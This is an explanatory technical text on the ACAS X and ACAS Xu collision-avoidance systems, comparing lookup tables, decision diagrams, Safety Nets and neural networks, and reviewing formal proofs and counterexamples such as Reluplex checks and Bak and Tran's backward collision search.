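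On one small circuit board, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average to give an advisory, and a neural network took 514. The slowest result was 5.8 milliseconds for the diagram and 16.4 for the network. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds. This guaranteed maximum is useful in aviation because designers have to plan for the slowest case.

The missing scores are a serious limitation because, as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge, the diagrams cannot handle several intruders at once without them. The diagrams also need the scores to handle uncertain measurements and penalties added in flight. If a penalty rules out the best advisory, the diagram contains no second choice. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

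#### Safety Nets

To build a Safety Net, Christensen and colleagues train a network and then run it at every grid point. Wherever its advisory differs from the table's, they store the table's advisory in a list of exceptions. In flight, the equipment would round the situation to the nearest grid point and use the stored advisory if that point is in the list, or the network's if it isn't. The equipment would therefore give the correct advisory at every grid point even with a poor network, but a poorer network needs a longer list.

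The networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. That leaves roughly 7,500 exceptions for turns and 800,000 for climbs and descents, and the list for climbs and descents accounts for 99% of the vertical system's size. Training the networks to pick the best advisory, without learning the scores, typically reduced the number of exceptions at least tenfold. Without the scores, these Safety Nets have the same limitation as the diagrams when there are several intruders or uncertain measurements.

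The reported memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the full ACAS X tables, which take at least 4 GiB, while their simplified version covers far fewer situations. For turns, it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft per second (about 120 knots), which leaves only 2.15 million states. Storing just the best advisory for each state, at one byte each, would take about 2.2 MB, less than half the size of the corresponding Safety Net. For climbs and descents, it would take about 36 MB, less than a sixth of the size of the corresponding Safety Net.

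Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list of exceptions would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They say that a version for the full range of speeds and distances would be considerably larger, and that their figures are not estimates for certified equipment. Their work shows how to make a network's advice match a table exactly, but whether this saves memory compared with a simple list at full scale is still untested.

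An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, gave a stronger guarantee for a smaller range of situations. Its designers divided those situations into 304,000 boxes and used proof software to check the network's advice throughout each box, including between the grid points. They stored the table's entries for any box that failed the check. They covered only aircraft at the same altitude, each flying at one fixed speed. Their smaller network took up about 122 MB.

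The 2026 version rounds its inputs to grid points, so the network never receives an input that its designers have not checked. But its advice changes as abruptly as the table's, and it lacks the smooth scores that Julian and colleagues credited for some of their networks' successes.

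## What has been proved about these systems?

Researchers have proved that some vertical advisories keep two aircraft apart if both fly as a mathematical model assumes. They have also proved many properties of single outputs of the neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu. But when Bak and Tran tried to prove that those networks always prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), they found cases where the networks did not. None of these results covers a whole encounter flown with certified equipment.

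Even a large set of simulations covers only a sample of possible encounters, while a formal proof covers every case its model allows, including cases nobody thought to simulate. The proof does not apply to situations outside the model.

### Safe regions for vertical advisories

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the ACAS X team to examine run 13, a development version of the airliner tables. They could not prove that ACAS X prevents every NMAC, because no advisory helps if the aircraft are already too close. They also could not check every situation directly, because one of the table's two parts has about 38 million points and the equipment interpolates between them.

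Instead, they worked out a safe region for each advisory. This is the set of intruder positions from which an NMAC cannot occur if the crew follows the advisory. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions, here the advisories. The model makes these assumptions:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, including its vertical speed.
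- The crew's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- Every measurement is exact.
- The crew responds within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more. For a strengthened advisory, the limits are three seconds and a third of g.
- Until the crew responds, the aircraft may accelerate up or down at a third of g, even in the wrong direction.

Because both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, the problem reduces to a side view. If they will pass more than 500 ft apart horizontally, no NMAC is possible. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one in a single vertical plane.

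For a climb advisory, the boundary of the safe region comes from the weakest climb the model allows. Once the aircraft has reached the advised rate, its height gain is:

height gained = V × t − (V − v)² / (2a)

Here V is the advised vertical speed, v the initial vertical speed, a the acceleration and t the time since the crew began to respond. If this weakest climb keeps the aircraft more than 100 ft above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 ft of each other horizontally, any stronger climb does too.

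Suppose two level aircraft are at the same altitude and one crew is told to climb at 1500 ft per minute, which is 25 ft per second. A quarter of g is about 8 ft per second squared, so the height gained is 25t − 39 ft. The aircraft is 100 ft higher after 5.6 seconds. The model's equations give these minimum times before the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally:

| What the crew does | Time needed for the climb to be provably safe |
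|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 s |
| Stays level for five seconds, then responds | 10.6 s |
| Accelerates downwards at a third of g for five seconds, then responds | 30 s |

The proof has to cover the last case, so it is much more cautious than a forecast of what a crew will probably do.

The same arithmetic applies to a descent. About 35 seconds before the collision over Überlingen, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend, so by this standard the advisory was provably safe. The model assumes that the intruder holds its altitude, and the aircraft collided because the Tupolev did not.

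The group also defined "clear of conflict" as safe when some other advisory would still be safe if the system issued it one second later, allowing for the crew's usual delay.

#### Making the proof practical

Jeannin and colleagues checked their proof with KeYmaera, a program that verifies each step of an argument about hybrid systems. They described every safe region in two ways and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. One refers to every future moment of the flight, which makes it easy to reason about but slow to evaluate. The other consists of explicit formulas that a computer can quickly apply to each table entry.

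The work took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives the explicit formulas from the flight path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shortens a safety proof for the explicit version from more than 200 proof commands to 16 by building on the proof for the simpler description. The safe regions do not depend on a particular table, so engineers can reuse them when the tables change.

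### Where the tables disagreed with the proof

Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advice at its grid points with the safe regions. The advice was provably safe in parts of the table, but in other states following it could lead to an NMAC. The group passed these counterexamples to the developers.

A disagreement of this kind is not necessarily an error in the table. The model allows behaviour that few crews would show, and its safe regions cover only advisories that would work without any later change. The comparison therefore treats a mild first advisory as unsafe if it would not be enough by itself, even if ACAS X would have strengthened it in time.

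In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) relaxed this requirement by accepting an advisory if the system could still correct it in time with a later one. This is a fairer test of instructions such as "do not climb", and it led the group to find unexpected behaviour in the tables. A disagreement that remains under the relaxed test is more concerning, because strengthening the advisory later would not guarantee safety either.

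The comparison covered only the stored table, not the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight or the instruction to level off between several intruders.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies at constant velocity and treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre too. This is closer to what happened over Überlingen, but a proof about such a game still has to be compared with the ACAS X tables before it applies to that system.

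Von Essen and Giannakopoulou instead used probabilistic model checking, in which a computer works through all the states of a model with known probabilities, such as the Markov decision process behind the tables, and calculates the chance of an event such as an NMAC. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos made a similar calculation for all 8.7 million states of their 2011 table. Calculating a probability suits a system designed for pilots whose responses are uncertain, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed probabilities and the grid. The safe regions need neither, because they cover continuous motion and any behaviour within the stated limits.

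### Why a neural network is hard to check

Because a network also has to be right between the table's grid points, a proof must cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed.

The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units (ReLUs) in the hidden layers. Each ReLU is either on, passing on its sum, or off, passing on zero. If we knew which were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, could quickly find its highest and lowest output over a range of inputs. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

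Katz and colleagues, who introduced the Reluplex method in 2017, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof represents logical puzzles as networks. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so one ReLU can compute "p or q or r". A network that combines many such units can represent puzzles known to be very hard, so a checker that was always fast would also solve those puzzles quickly.

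Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. To check a property, it searches for an input that violates the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the search rules out every possibility, the property holds.

#### An example with two units

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x and two units. The first unit outputs a = max(0, x), the second outputs b = max(0, −x), and the network's output is y = a + b. The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

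The solver looks for an input that makes y greater than 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y could be as high as 2 as far as these bounds show. That is not enough to decide, so the solver splits the problem according to the state of the first unit:

- If the first unit is on, x is at least 0 and a equals x. The second unit then receives a negative number or zero, so b is 0. The output is x, which is at most 1.
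- If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and a is 0. The output is −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds. The two units had four combinations of on and off, but fixing one unit also determined the other, so two cases were enough. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the case with the first unit on would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

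Reluplex avoids splitting where it can. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent, then repairs the mismatch. Suppose it is looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. It then sets a to 0.5 to match, and does the same for the first unit's incoming sum and then x. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without splitting.

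In the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties and checked each on one to 45 networks. In their networks, the lowest-scoring advisory is the best. The times below are totals over all the networks where the check gave a result.

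| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer in 4 | 110 h |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 h |
| 3. If the intruder is close and head-on, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 h |
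| 4. The same if the intruder is close ahead, flying the same way but slower | 42 | Held | 3.5 h |
| 5. If the intruder is very near and approaching from the left, the advice is strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 h |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 h |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
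| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 h |
| 9. If an intruder is near, the advice is strong left, even after weak right | 1 | Held | 28 h |
| 10. If the intruder is very far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 h |

These times were long, but existing programs did much worse. On eight simpler tests with a limit of four hours each, two general-purpose logic solvers solved none and two others solved two each. A commercial linear programming tool solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

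Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a turn advisory even if the intruder is far away. Checking property 8 revealed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the group expected to remove it by retraining the network.

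They also checked whether small changes in the input could change the advice. Around three of five test points, no shift of up to 0.1 in the network's input values could change it. Around the other two, a shift of 0.05 could, but one of 0.025 could not. These results apply only near the points tested. When they tried to prove a similar property for all inputs at once, the method worked only on small networks.

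Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, which leaves some doubt about all the positive results. The program measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

#### Later tools

Much of the later work saves time by using an exact search only where a rough calculation isn't enough. The designers of the 2021 Safety Net, for example, first ran a fast approximate tool on every box of situations. Christensen and colleagues report that the designers used Reluplex and another exact solver only on the boxes the fast tool left undecided.

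In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) checked a smaller network in place of the original. They joined the two into a single network that outputs the difference between them, then calculated the largest value that output can take. If the small network satisfies a property by at least that margin, the original satisfies it too. They used this method to speed up checks of the ACAS Xu networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex beyond aviation by adapting it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

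Tools have become faster, but a comparison of several methods for aircraft collision avoidance, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found that none could both settle every case and scale to large problems.

### The same properties on the certified tables

In 2026 Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the certified ACAS Xu tables, using the binary decision diagrams that reproduce the tables' advice exactly. They combined each diagram with the conditions of a property and the opposite of the required advice. The property holds if no state satisfies all three. Any state that does is a counterexample, which they could look up in the original table.

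Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 held for all five tables, and property 8 held for the one table it concerns. The other four failed for some previous advisories:

| Property | Previous advisories for which it failed |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Weak right, strong right |
| 7 | Weak left, weak right |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved on the networks do not hold for the tables those networks were meant to copy, but the conflict is smaller than this suggests. Katz and colleagues checked properties 5 and 7 only on networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies both. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not store, so the two groups may not have tested the same statements. The networks were also based on an earlier prototype of the table.

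Property 8 gives the clearest comparison. The table satisfies it and the network does not, so the fault lies with the network.

Boniol and colleagues also ask whether the table or the property should count as the correct specification. If a table violates a property, either the advice is bad or the requirement is poorly written. Property 5 shows how a requirement can miss its purpose. It covers intruders 250 to 400 ft away, and Katz and colleagues tested it on the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, so by the usual definition those aircraft are already in an NMAC.

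Exact diagrams make it easier to write better requirements because they can include relations between quantities. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, that ACAS Xu should not advise a turn for an intruder coming from behind at no more than the aircraft's own speed, and all five tables satisfied it. Many verification tools for neural networks accept only a separate range for each input, so they cannot express a comparison between the two speeds.

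### Why correct outputs do not guarantee avoidance

All eleven properties are open-loop, meaning that each describes a single output for a given set of inputs. Pilots and regulators care whether the aircraft stay apart throughout the encounter. That is a closed-loop property, because each advisory changes the flight path, which determines the next input.

Property 3 requires a turn when the intruder is 1500 to 1800 ft ahead and each aircraft is flying towards the other at 960 ft per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 ft sideways. A network that gave its first warning at that distance would satisfy the property but fail to prevent the collision.

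The property also allows a turn in either direction, so a network could satisfy it every second while advising left, then right, then left again, and the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. A proof that rules this out has to include the motion of both aircraft.

#### Following the encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed a simplified research version of the ACAS Xu turn logic, called Horizontal CAS. Their method, as Bak and Tran summarise it, divides the possible situations into small cells and finds every advisory the networks could give anywhere in each cell. It then finds which cells the aircraft could reach next. If repeating this never leads to a cell that contains an NMAC, the system is safe under the model.

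The method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a delayed response, as long as they stay within set limits. It overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a collision it finds may not be possible in reality.

Julian and Kochenderfer obtained safety guarantees for one pair of speeds, 200 and 185 ft per second, or about 120 and 110 knots. Their system had fewer networks than the ACAS Xu prototype and half as many units in each layer, but the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time for 74 million cells. Each cell took only about a hundredth of a second, but the number of cells would grow rapidly if the speeds could vary.

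#### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran allowed each aircraft any speed in the networks' range, up to 1200 ft per second. They assumed that the system had perfect sensors and followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favored the system, so a failure could not be due only to uncertain sensors or slow responses.

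They started from the collisions and searched backwards:

1. They divided all the possible NMAC states into groups, using steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. With the possible previous advisories and vertical movements, this gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where both aircraft must have been one second earlier if a given advisory was in force.
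3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations, rounded to the same steps, and kept only the ones in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. They repeated this second by second. A path was complete when the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system starts to operate.

If every path ends before reaching that distance, the rounded system is safe. Rounding gives the networks a finite number of inputs, so the method only needs to run them, without analyzing their units. It therefore works for networks of any size or type.

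A completed path shows a collision in the rounded system, but that collision might not occur in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft no longer collided, they halved the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original.

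They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. These are some of the cases:

- A slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.
- An intruder was approaching from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving away from its path. The networks turned it back into the intruder's way.
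- In an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The intruder had just passed directly behind, where the number for its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

The most worrying encounter is the one in which the networks turned the aircraft back, because there would have been no collision without the system. A low overall risk ratio can hide such cases, since it averages them with the many encounters in which the system helps.

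#### How rare are these collisions?

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations without sensor errors, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average batch contained 17 collisions. In these collisions, the aircraft using the system flew at an average of 133 ft per second and the intruder at 998. When the vertical gap was closing, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision.

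The simulations missed much of what the backward search found. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 ft per second, but the backward search found one at 882 ft per second. This does not contradict the simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which the networks were about as safe as the table, because a system can greatly reduce the average risk and still cause collisions in particular states.

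"Unsafe" in the title of Bak and Tran's paper therefore means that the networks fail in some permitted situations. The study does not show how often drones would meet those situations in real traffic, and it does not compare the networks with the lookup table, which might fail in some of the same encounters.

#### A proof for fast aircraft only

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe if the aircraft's own speed is between 1000 and 1200 ft per second. The proof used finer steps, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. In the range from 950 to 1000 ft per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964 ft per second.

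The proved speed range starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof is of little use for most drones. At the two speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used, the backward search proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

Bak and Tran's proofs also check for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2000 ft per second cross a zone 1000 ft wide in half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time, but until someone does this, the guarantee is weakest for fast head-on encounters.

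### Assumptions that no proof removes

Some of these studies relax one assumption or another, but none removes them all:

- Sensor error. Jeannin and colleagues and Bak and Tran assume exact measurements. Julian and Kochenderfer's method allows errors within fixed limits. ACAS X itself averages the scores over several possible positions, so its advice in flight may differ from the advice for any one of them.
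- The response to an advisory. Jeannin and colleagues allow a delay of up to five seconds but require the crew to comply after that, which many crews in the European radar data did not do. A crew that keeps flying against its advisory, as the Tupolev's did, is outside the model.
- More than two aircraft. All these closed-loop studies consider one intruder.
- An intruder that manoeuvres. Cleaveland and colleagues allow this in their game, but Bak and Tran point out that no system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to collide. A proof has to limit what the intruder may do. Jeannin and colleagues also exclude an intruder that is following its own advisories, so their result does not cover two coordinated airliners.
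- The gap between research copies and certified equipment. Run 13 was a development version, and Bak and Tran studied an early prototype. Christensen and colleagues report that the certified versions have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified research systems. Certified equipment also includes tracking software, coordination and penalties added in flight.

Boniol and colleagues worked with the certified tables but proved only open-loop properties of the turn advisories. ACAS Xu already uses rounding to read its table, so Bak and Tran's backward search might work on the certified tables without the approximation it needs for the networks. The search would have to handle 449 million states and would still assume an intruder that flies straight.
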